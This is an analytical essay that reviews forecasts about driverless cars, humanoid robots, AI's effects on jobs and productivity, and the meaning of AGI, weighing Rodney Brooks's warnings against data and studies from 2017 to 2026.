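Waymo has had the most trouble with regulators over freeways. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had recalled its cars over the problem and started bringing back freeway rides in late July, but the problem recurred.

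Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. It still paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A computer could already follow a clear freeway lane in 1987, but the cars of 2026 failed where cones or police had changed the usual rules.

### The people who help the cars

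When a Waymo car's software is uncertain what to do, it can request help from a person in a control center, who looks at images from the car's cameras and answers a question or gives an instruction, such as to turn left instead of right. The car still steers and brakes itself. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also describes customer agents who talk to passengers and gig workers who use an app called Honk to find stranded cars. Waymo pays the gig workers about $20 for a job such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

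This arrangement broke down on December 20, 2025, when a power cut spread across San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, as human drivers do, but the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. As the outage grew, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

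Three days later, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage, and that a spike in confirmation requests had caused the delays. It described the confirmation step as a precaution from its early days that had worked in smaller outages, and said it would now send the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". Brooks read the statement as an admission that Waymo had left a debugging feature in its software and had too few people to support it. He wrote that engineers normally remove the need for such a feature before a large launch, and that Waymo was now removing a safety check because it could not staff it.

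The two accounts differ mainly on whether the step was prudent or a sign that the product was unfinished. Neither Waymo nor Brooks gives the number of requests, but later figures suggest how easily a power cut could overwhelm the staff. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team dealt with 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day. If cars had asked for help at a third of those 7,000 dark signals, staff would have had over 2,300 requests from one city within hours, when the fleet was much smaller.

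Hubbard's data show 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, whereas Brooks wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis were believed to need remote help every few miles. The count may leave out help that staff give while a car is moving, so the true rate could be higher. But a remote worker who answers questions cannot brake for a child who runs into the road, so the low crash rate is mostly due to the software.

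Because its cars use remote help, Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised in 2017, a car that needs no human input beyond a destination. Brooks says a car that uses remote help falls short of "level 4", the industry's term for driving that never needs a human to take over within a set area and set conditions. But the engineering standard that defines the levels allows remote advice as long as the car does the driving.

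An encounter Brooks had in November 2025 also suggests that driverless cars lack wider understanding. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep, narrow street outside his house when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He walked toward it until it backed up, but it tried twice more before turning around, probably on a remote worker's instruction. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck was staying put. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it fits Brooks's point that a car can drive well on most streets without a human driver's understanding of what other people are doing.

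### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. The idea that what people find easy can be very hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved so recently that we are still bad at it, and a machine can catch up quickly.

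A lack of training data has also slowed robotics. People have written down much of what they know about law or algebra, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they button a shirt.

The pattern has held up well in one respect. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures, while Brooks could find no reliable demonstration of a robot that helps an old person out of bed, washes them or takes them to the toilet. But the pattern is a poor guide to when machines will master a task. Recognizing a dog in a photo was once a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, and deep learning made it routine within a few years of 2012. A forecaster who relied on the paradox would also have expected machines to struggle with everyday conversation, which language models now handle well.

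### Brooks's case against humanoids

Promises about humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, resemble those made about driverless cars in 2016. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects 10% of American households to have one by 2030, which would mean about 13 million robots. Brooks himself predicts that robots' dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His reasons concern touch, falls and the safety of people nearby.

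Many companies train robots by showing them videos of people at work. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data because a video doesn't record what the hand feels. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. In a lab demonstration Brooks described, a person with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. Most of the robot hands he has seen in company videos only pinch, and they pinch slowly. They don't reach for things out of sight or handle several small objects at once.

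A two-legged robot also has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power in an emergency, but a walking robot without power may fall on whoever pressed it. Taller robots are more dangerous when they fall, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much. Many makers are therefore introducing lighter models, but those can't carry much or steady an elderly person, which is one of the main jobs companies propose for them.

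Brooks knows the field well. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands that had arms but no legs. He also has a competing interest, because his current company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that people can grab and steer.

### Two robot tests from November 2026

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. His statement is out of date, because Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

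The trial was a proof of concept, and a 96% success rate is less impressive on a production line than in a laboratory. If a robot handled 120 parts an hour and failed with 4% of them, someone would have to step in about five times an hour. A job with ten steps, each with a 96% chance of success, would succeed only 66% of the time. A factory can present parts in the same way every time and keep people at a distance, so the result does little to resolve Brooks's doubts about homes, where he says robots would meet stairs, clutter and people in the way.

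Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is evidence against the idea that skill with words and skill with bodies are unrelated. But the model still failed 39 times, and in a simulation where falls do no damage and a simplified model of contact replaces real touch.

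Both results make it less likely that useful factory humanoids are decades away. For home care, the best evidence still supports Brooks. He reported in mid-2026 that there was also no convincing demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into an ordinary house. Even the small robots that deliver food on sidewalks need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third on call to take over remotely.

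### What causes the delay, and what software escapes

Five obstacles have slowed these machines, and they affect chatbots and coding tools very differently.

| Obstacle | Cars and robots | Chatbots and coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | The machine must cope at once or stop safely | The user can often notice and discard a bad answer |
| Proof of safety | Takes years of driving | Developers usually test for weeks or months |
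| Hardware | Companies must build and maintain every machine | Users own the devices; developers need data centers |
| Regulation | Permits from states and national governments | Few permits before release |
| Cost | Each new vehicle is a large expense | One more user costs little, apart from computing |

Rare events seem to have mattered most for cars, because they also make safety slow to prove. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. If people cause r deaths per mile, cars with the same rate have a chance of about e^(−rN) of driving N miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when N is about 3/r. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour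 would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

Waymo reached about that distance only in 2026, and its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Injuries are common enough that Waymo can already show its cars cause fewer of them. It will need many more miles to say with confidence that they also cause fewer deaths, and each major software change makes the old miles weaker evidence.

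Regulation explains less of the delay than companies sometimes suggest. Arizona welcomed driverless cars in 2015, yet Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public there until 2020. California is stricter, but Waymo gives most of its rides there, about 357,000 a week in September 2026.

Cost could still limit the robotaxi business. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other ventures, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money, but judging by Hubbard's figures, remote help seems to be a small part of the problem. There were about four stops per 100 rides, so if each took a worker five minutes, the average would be 12 seconds of work per ride, compared with perhaps 15 minutes for a taxi driver. Empty driving looks more expensive, since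 it wears out the cars without bringing in fares. In California, 48% of Waymo's miles had no passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second.

Software avoids most of the hardware problem and, for everyday uses, much of the regulation and safety testing, but it must still handle rare events. Chatbots spread quickly despite their mistakes because a person usually reads the answer before acting on it. An AI agent that moves money or changes a patient's prescription without human review faces much the same problem as a robotaxi, and its developer may need years of evidence before a bank or hospital will rely on it.

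## Have jobs and economic output changed as predicted?

The MarketWatch story that provoked Brooks in 2017 predicted that robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years, and its chart showed the number of American grounds workers falling from a million to 50,000. Both claims go back to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013).

### What Frey and Osborne measured

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first sorted 70 occupations by hand. They marked an occupation as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then trained an algorithm on these judgments, using nine ratings of what each job demands, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The algorithm estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American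 workers, and this figure is the source of the phrase "half of today's jobs".

The algorithm agreed well with the people who had supplied the judgments. Given one occupation they considered automatable and one they didn't, it gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89% of the time. But this shows only that their opinions were consistent, since nobody knew yet what would happen to any of these jobs. Oddly, the algorithm gave waiters a 94% probability, although the researchers had marked them as not automatable.

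Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They loosely guessed that machines could do the work within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". MarketWatch's 10 to 20 years came from that guess, which was not a prediction of when employers would have replaced the workers.

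The estimate also depends heavily on treating an occupation as a single unit. The Journalist's Resource cites a 2016 White House report that put the share of American jobs at risk of automation over two decades at 9% to 47%. Economists reached the 9% figure by looking at the tasks individual workers do. They found that most people in "high-risk" occupations had some tasks that a machine could not take over.

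Frey and Osborne expected automation to affect mainly low-wage workers with little education, and their ranking has held up only in part. Their estimates of a 96% chance of automation for office clerks and 99% for telemarketers still look reasonable. But they gave mathematicians 4.7%, developers of software applications 4.2% and writers 3.8%, compared with 95% for landscapers and groundskeepers. AI has since proved famous conjectures and learned to program, while people still do most landscaping work. Applying Moravec's paradox, which implies that manual work is harder to automate than abstract reasoning, would have produced a better ranking of these jobs.

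### The grounds workers

Brooks doubted the forecast in 2017, answering that no robots were doing this work. The million jobs on the chart do not appear to have begun disappearing since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Grounds Maintenance Workers*, the United States had 1,188,600 landscaping and groundskeeping workers in 2025. A separate bureau survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, gave 929,930 a few years earlier.

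Employment would have to fall by 23% a year to get from 1,188,600 workers in 2025 to 50,000 in 2037, the last year in the story's forecast. The Bureau projects a 5% rise by 2035. That projection is weak evidence about the effect of robots, however, because the Bureau's method assumes ordinary technological progress, as Frey and Osborne pointed out. The record so far is better evidence, and employment has not collapsed, even though robotic lawnmowers were already on sale in 2017. Those mowers do only one of a grounds worker's many tasks, which also include planting, pruning and laying sod.

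### The American labor market in late 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Unemployment would probably be high if AI had already eliminated a large share of jobs, but it was 4.0% in November 2026.

The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If all of the million people who left had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would be about 4.6% in a labor force of about 170 million, still far below Amodei's range. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink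 the labor force, so the true figure is lower.

Weak hiring can have many causes besides AI, and AI also creates some jobs. Rainey attributes part of November's gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to investment in AI. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

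Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. They may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

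### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined those missing hires in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI and employment. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

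Employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment for these young workers had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall was 19%. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15%. There was no such gap among workers in their late thirties and forties.

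Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, not dismissing more of them. The decline was largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment held steady or grew where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. This pattern makes AI a plausible cause, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it. The result changed little when they excluded technology firms or computer occupations.

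Other checks weaken this result. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrank the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI from 18 percentage points to nine. It is hard to know which figure is better. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also hurt them because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

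Exposed jobs had also risen 13 points relative to others early in the pandemic, and have since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were over by November 2022. The remaining 17 or so came afterward.

The largest doubt is about the sample, since ADP's clients are bigger than typical employers. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a range that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data for a similar period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators rather than an estimate of what AI has caused.

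### Why the studies can disagree

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Results from France and Canada are more mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI.

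The French results are compatible, because a large drop in hiring can have little immediate effect on headcount. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally replaces 50 of them a year with new graduates and halves that number, its headcount falls by only 2.5% in the first year, which a researcher might not be able to distinguish from noise. Young people also make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

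The American study measures how far employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind employment in other jobs. It therefore cannot detect a slump that affects both equally, and it can count the same person twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other. Suppose each group would have had 100 young workers, but ten people become electricians instead of programmers. The exposed group then has 90 workers and the other has 110, so exposed jobs are 18% behind, although total employment hasn't changed. Something like this has probably happened, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 1.9%.

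In Canada, hiring fell in both kinds of job, which suggests a cause that affects all young people, such as a weak economy. AI could still have had a smaller effect that the data are too coarse to show. Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which is common in many of the exposed occupations and may make firms less willing to train beginners. One team found that accounting for remote work removed much of the link between AI and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that team's method as closely as their own data allowed, and the link remained.

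The studies make it very unlikely that an economy-wide loss of jobs had occurred by mid-2026. They don't settle whether AI caused most, some or almost none of the trouble young people have had in exposed jobs. In January 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger, Brooks said that people's tasks might shift but "the jobs are not going away". This was sound for workers who already had jobs, but it would have been risky advice for a student hoping for a first job in an exposed occupation.

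### Productivity and the J-curve

AI could also change the economy without reducing employment, by letting the same workers produce more. Productivity was growing slowly around the time Brooks wrote. In *Ready for a Robot Co-Worker?*, Rapp and O'Keefe (2017) reported that it grew 1.2% a year at American businesses from 2007 to 2016, compared with 2.2% in the 1990s, and hoped that automation would speed up growth.

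Productivity growth in the United States has sped up somewhat. In the Financial Times in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. Total output grew by 2.8% in 2024 and about 2% in 2025, after inflation, which is ordinary for the United States. Some of that growth came from building data centers, which adds to output whether or not anyone gets more work done with AI.

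A rough calculation suggests that AI explains only part of the rise in productivity. American workers used generative AI in about 6% of their work hours by spring 2026. If it made them 25% more productive in those hours, overall output per hour would be about 1.6% higher, or less than half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared. Productivity also varies from year to year, and it rises when firms stop hiring but maintain their output. In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

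Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with what they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to reorganize first, and official statistics count the cost of reorganizing but mostly leave out what the firm gets in return.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year. When it introduces AI, ten workers spend a year cleaning up records, redesigning procedures and training colleagues, so output drops to $9 million. Total hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but the statistics don't count them as output. A few years later, all 100 workers are back at their normal jobs and the firm produces $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although it is only 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later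 rise form a J.

Electric motors followed roughly this course, with factory productivity surging only in the 1920s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden assets tied to computers would have made American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official figure.

Like Amara's law, the J-curve can accommodate almost any result. It can explain poor productivity by saying that firms are still investing, and good productivity by saying that they have begun to benefit. Researchers can test it by comparing firms. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity dropped after firms adopted AI, while early adopters that survived grew faster later. Their data mostly predate chatbots, which need less reorganization than industrial AI, so the dip may be shallower this time. The gains may also be smaller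 if firms adopt chatbots without reorganizing.

### Fifty years or ten?

Brooks thinks a technology needs 50 years or more to reshape the economy. He describes this as essentially a human lifetime and suggests that the two are connected. If the 50 years began with ChatGPT's launch, AI would not reshape the economy before the 2070s.

Brooks doesn't define "reshape", and how long the change took in his own examples depends on the definition. The first modern container ship sailed from New Jersey in 1956, and by the 1980s containers carried much of the world's trade in manufactured goods. By that measure, containers reshaped trade in about 30 years, but they took about 50 if reshaping trade includes the boom in Chinese exports, which came only after 2000.

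Many economists expect AI to have large effects much sooner. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise the world's output by 7% over ten years. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in July 2026 in "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy.

The most prominent doubter among economists is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, also a Nobel laureate. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Brynjolfsson have been sparring in public for months, and that Acemoglu's models give far lower productivity gains. Acemoglu's 2024 calculation is simple enough to check:

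gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

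The first number already looks low because workers use AI in more than 4.6% of their hours, although using AI during an hour is a looser standard than handing over a task. The second number comes from experiments with 2023 models. But even if AI eventually affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 6%, comparable to a few good years of ordinary growth. For a transformation, AI would have to take over most tasks or create new products and discoveries, which the formula leaves out. The economists therefore disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, while Brooks's 50 years depends on how slowly people and firms change.

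### Which forecasts have reached their dates?

The deadline for Hinton's forecast about radiologists has passed, and the forecast was wrong about their jobs. Most of the other well-known forecasts are for dates still in the future.

| Forecast | Made in | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester: automation costs 10 million American jobs | 2017 | 2027 |
| MarketWatch: robots take half of jobs | 2017 | 2027 to 2037 |
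| Wadhwa: 80 to 90% of American jobs disappear | By 2017 | About 2027 to 2032 |
| McKinsey: up to 800 million workers displaced worldwide | 2017 | 2030 |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10 to 20% | 2025 | 2026 to 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs: world output 7% higher | 2023 | About 2033 |
| Brooks: AI reshapes the economy | 2026 | 2070s or later |

The Forrester figure comes from Robotics 24/7's *Rise of Robots Will Change Future Jobs Reports* (2017), and the McKinsey figure comes from Scribani's *Is a robot coming for your job?* (2018).

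The predicted mass job losses are far behind schedule. If robots were to take half of jobs at a steady pace over 20 years, more than a fifth of all jobs would be gone by now, but American payrolls have grown by more than ten million since 2017. A forecaster who took Brooks's warning about deployment seriously and expected almost no overall loss by 2026 would have been much closer. The warning gave less of an advantage over other forecasters, most of whom also didn't expect large effects on employment by now.

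If AI's abilities keep growing exponentially, most of the job losses would come near the end of the forecast period, so it would be wrong to assume a steady pace. The forecasts for the 2030s could therefore still come true, but it is too late for the earliest ones. For robots to have taken half of all jobs by 2027, American employers would have to cut tens of millions of jobs within about a year.

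The economist Robert Gordon doubts that recent inventions can match electricity or the car. Brynjolfsson has bet him that American productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

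## Were the warnings about magic, vague words and film plots sound?

Three of Brooks's warnings concern how people argue about AI rather than how fast it improves or spreads. They are harder to score than the others because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

### Newton's iPhone

Brooks explained the warning about magic with a thought experiment. A time machine brings Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, where someone hands him an iPhone. It plays church music he knows, shows a film of the English countryside and displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had discovered that white light is a mixture of colors, so the glowing screen would interest him, but he could not explain the device or guess its limits. Because a prism works forever, he might not realize that the phone needs charging. He might also wonder whether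 something that gives light without fire could turn lead into gold.

Brooks thought people arguing about AGI were in Newton's position. When he questioned whether anyone should fear it, they told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He replied in MIT Technology Review that this was not an argument, because nobody knew whether AGI could exist, how to build it, or what its limits were. A forecaster who followed his warning would give little weight to any claim that sets no limits on what a future machine could do.

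Asking about limits is useful and often takes only a little arithmetic. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Helen Toner advises people who expect AI to transform the world to describe concrete milestones, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so at that rate our energy use would exceed all of the sunlight within four years. Anyone who predicts growth beyond that point must explain where the energy would come from and how the Earth would get rid of the heat. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to cure a disease in a week also has to explain how it would shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

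Even a vague claim may imply something measurable. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors expected the growth of 5 or 10% a year that some AI company leaders talk about, real rates would be near 10%. By September 2026 they had risen three to four points since 2021 but were nowhere near 10%. Investors could be wrong, and as a group they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do.

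Brooks's advice gives a forecaster no way to tell an impossible ability from one that is nine years off. Suppose two travelers had described the phone to Newton without showing it to him, one saying that it could turn lead into gold and the other that it could carry his voice to China. Newton knew of no mechanism for either, so he would have had no good reason to believe one traveler over the other.

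Forecasters in 2017 had the same difficulty. Nobody had a working method for building a program that could discuss a photo of people playing frisbee, prove the Riemann hypothesis or run a household without supervision. The first took about six years and the second nine, while the third has still not happened. A June 2017 paper had already described the network design behind today's language models, but hardly anyone could have told from it which of the three would come first.

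Brooks knew he might be too cautious. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and said he should probably be wary of it himself.

Brooks could have made more use of the human brain as evidence. It is a physical object that reasons, plans and learns new skills on about 20 watts. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he argues that responsible skeptics shouldn't assume that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could copy. A prediction that a machine will match people at some task is therefore mainly a claim about how long it will take. Brooks's warning has more force against claims about abilities far beyond any person's, because there is no existing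 example of those.

The warning about magic, strictly applied, covers only claims that set no limits on what AI could do, and nobody can score those as right or wrong. A forecaster who applied it to every ability that AI had no known method for achieving would have made worse forecasts about mathematics and programming.

### Words that changed their meaning

Brooks's main example of a suitcase word was "learning". Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and learning to write code is very different from learning one's way around a city. In 2017 engineers mostly used the word for adjusting a network's connections with many examples. Since GPT-3 they have also used it when a model reads a few examples in a request and continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model's connections, so the model itself retains nothing when the conversation ends.

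Some products work around this by saving notes and giving them to the model later. But in January 2026 Brooks wrote that language models would still need some separate form of memory, and probably continuous updating, to follow events from one day to the next as people do. An employer who hears that an AI system has "learned" the firm's filing rules could easily overestimate how much it will remember the next day.

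However, the right amount of skepticism about such words changes over time. "Write" was also on Brooks's list of verbs, and in 2017 it made sense to be suspicious of a report that a program could write. By 2026, people could judge a model's work by reading the essay or running the software it produced, whatever had gone on inside the model. Someone who was still as skeptical as in 2017 would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

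"Self-driving" has changed even more. Brooks recalls that it originally described a car that a family could own and tell where to go, with nobody on board or elsewhere having to do anything more. Now it usually refers to a taxi service such as Waymo's, whose cars sometimes ask remote staff for help. Companies have benefited from the looser use of such words. Tesla began selling a driver-assistance package as "Full Self-Driving" in 2016 and added the word "Supervised" only in 2024. Brooks also points out that "flying car", which used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, now means an electric helicopter that can't drive.

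Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to stretch too. He predicts that makers will replace the legs with wheels, and many of the hands with simple grippers or suction cups, but keep the name. He already uses the term loosely himself, writing that only his former company has deployed humanoids at scale to do real work, although its robots had no legs.

Shifting definitions can help a skeptic in other ways. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count it, because the cars get remote help, and he lists such cases separately under "hemming and hawing". His strict definition is fair in that it matches what companies were promising when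 he made the forecast, but it also lets him avoid counting the forecast as wrong when most passengers would call the service driverless.

In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the definition for a different forecast, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. This time he counted Waymo's service. The change made his forecast easier to refute, so he was not favoring himself, but it added little risk because Waymo was still in only 15 cities four months later.

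### Has AGI arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In March, on a podcast where he also declared that AGI existed, Huang had defined it as an AI able to create a company worth $1 billion. An analyst told Roytburg that this would remain hypothetical until someone saw an AI agent, or one person with an AI model, build such a company. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips.

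Other current definitions lead to later dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and in 2026 he expected it within two to three years, by 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

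In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition under which employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and finds that AI clearly hasn't met it. Some people reply that the models are intelligent enough and lack only the right supporting software. Todd answers that the models also lack some skills themselves, and that building the software is a large part of the challenge anyway. The experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as their median date for a similar standard, limited to non-physical work. So depending on the definition, AGI either arrived by March 2026 or, by the panel's median forecast, is more than twenty years away.

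*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to settle what the term means. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the most serious weakness in storing long-term memories. Marcus is one of the 33 co-authors, so at least one prominent skeptic has agreed in advance to a scale that could show he was wrong.

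Toner compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from far away. Researchers began using the term in the early 2000s to distinguish general AI from programs that did one thing, such as reading zip codes, and the details hardly mattered then. AI has since become very good at some things while remaining poor at others, so it meets some definitions of AGI and falls far short of others. If AGI only has to be general instead of narrow, Toner thinks ChatGPT qualified in 2022.

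Both sides have also changed what counts as AGI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and hold its own in office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Another old proposal required the machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Many recent definitions mention only "cognitive" abilities, which leaves out the physical work that machines do worst and makes it easier to claim AGI.

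Skeptics have raised the standard elsewhere. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do.

Brooks's warning about suitcase words was good advice here. Asking what Huang meant by AGI would have taught a forecaster more than arguing about whether he was right. Toner suggests replacing the term with the specific change the speaker means, such as AI that does all the work of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. People could at least agree on whether those had happened.

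### Did the machines arrive gradually?

Brooks illustrated the warning about Hollywood scenarios with *Bicentennial Man*, a 1999 film in which a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who then picks up a printed newspaper. He expected arrogant, unpleasant machines to come first, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones. He also expected people to change both the machines and their surroundings long before any superintelligence appeared.

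Some people do treat fiction as evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit a leading AI company, as calling it an important fact that everyone who writes science fiction about AI sees a big risk of a takeover. Writers need conflict for a plot, so their agreement would be poor evidence. They also don't all agree, since the robot in *Bicentennial Man* is gentle. But the more serious arguments about AI risk start from how developers train their systems, so Brooks's criticism of films does not affect them.

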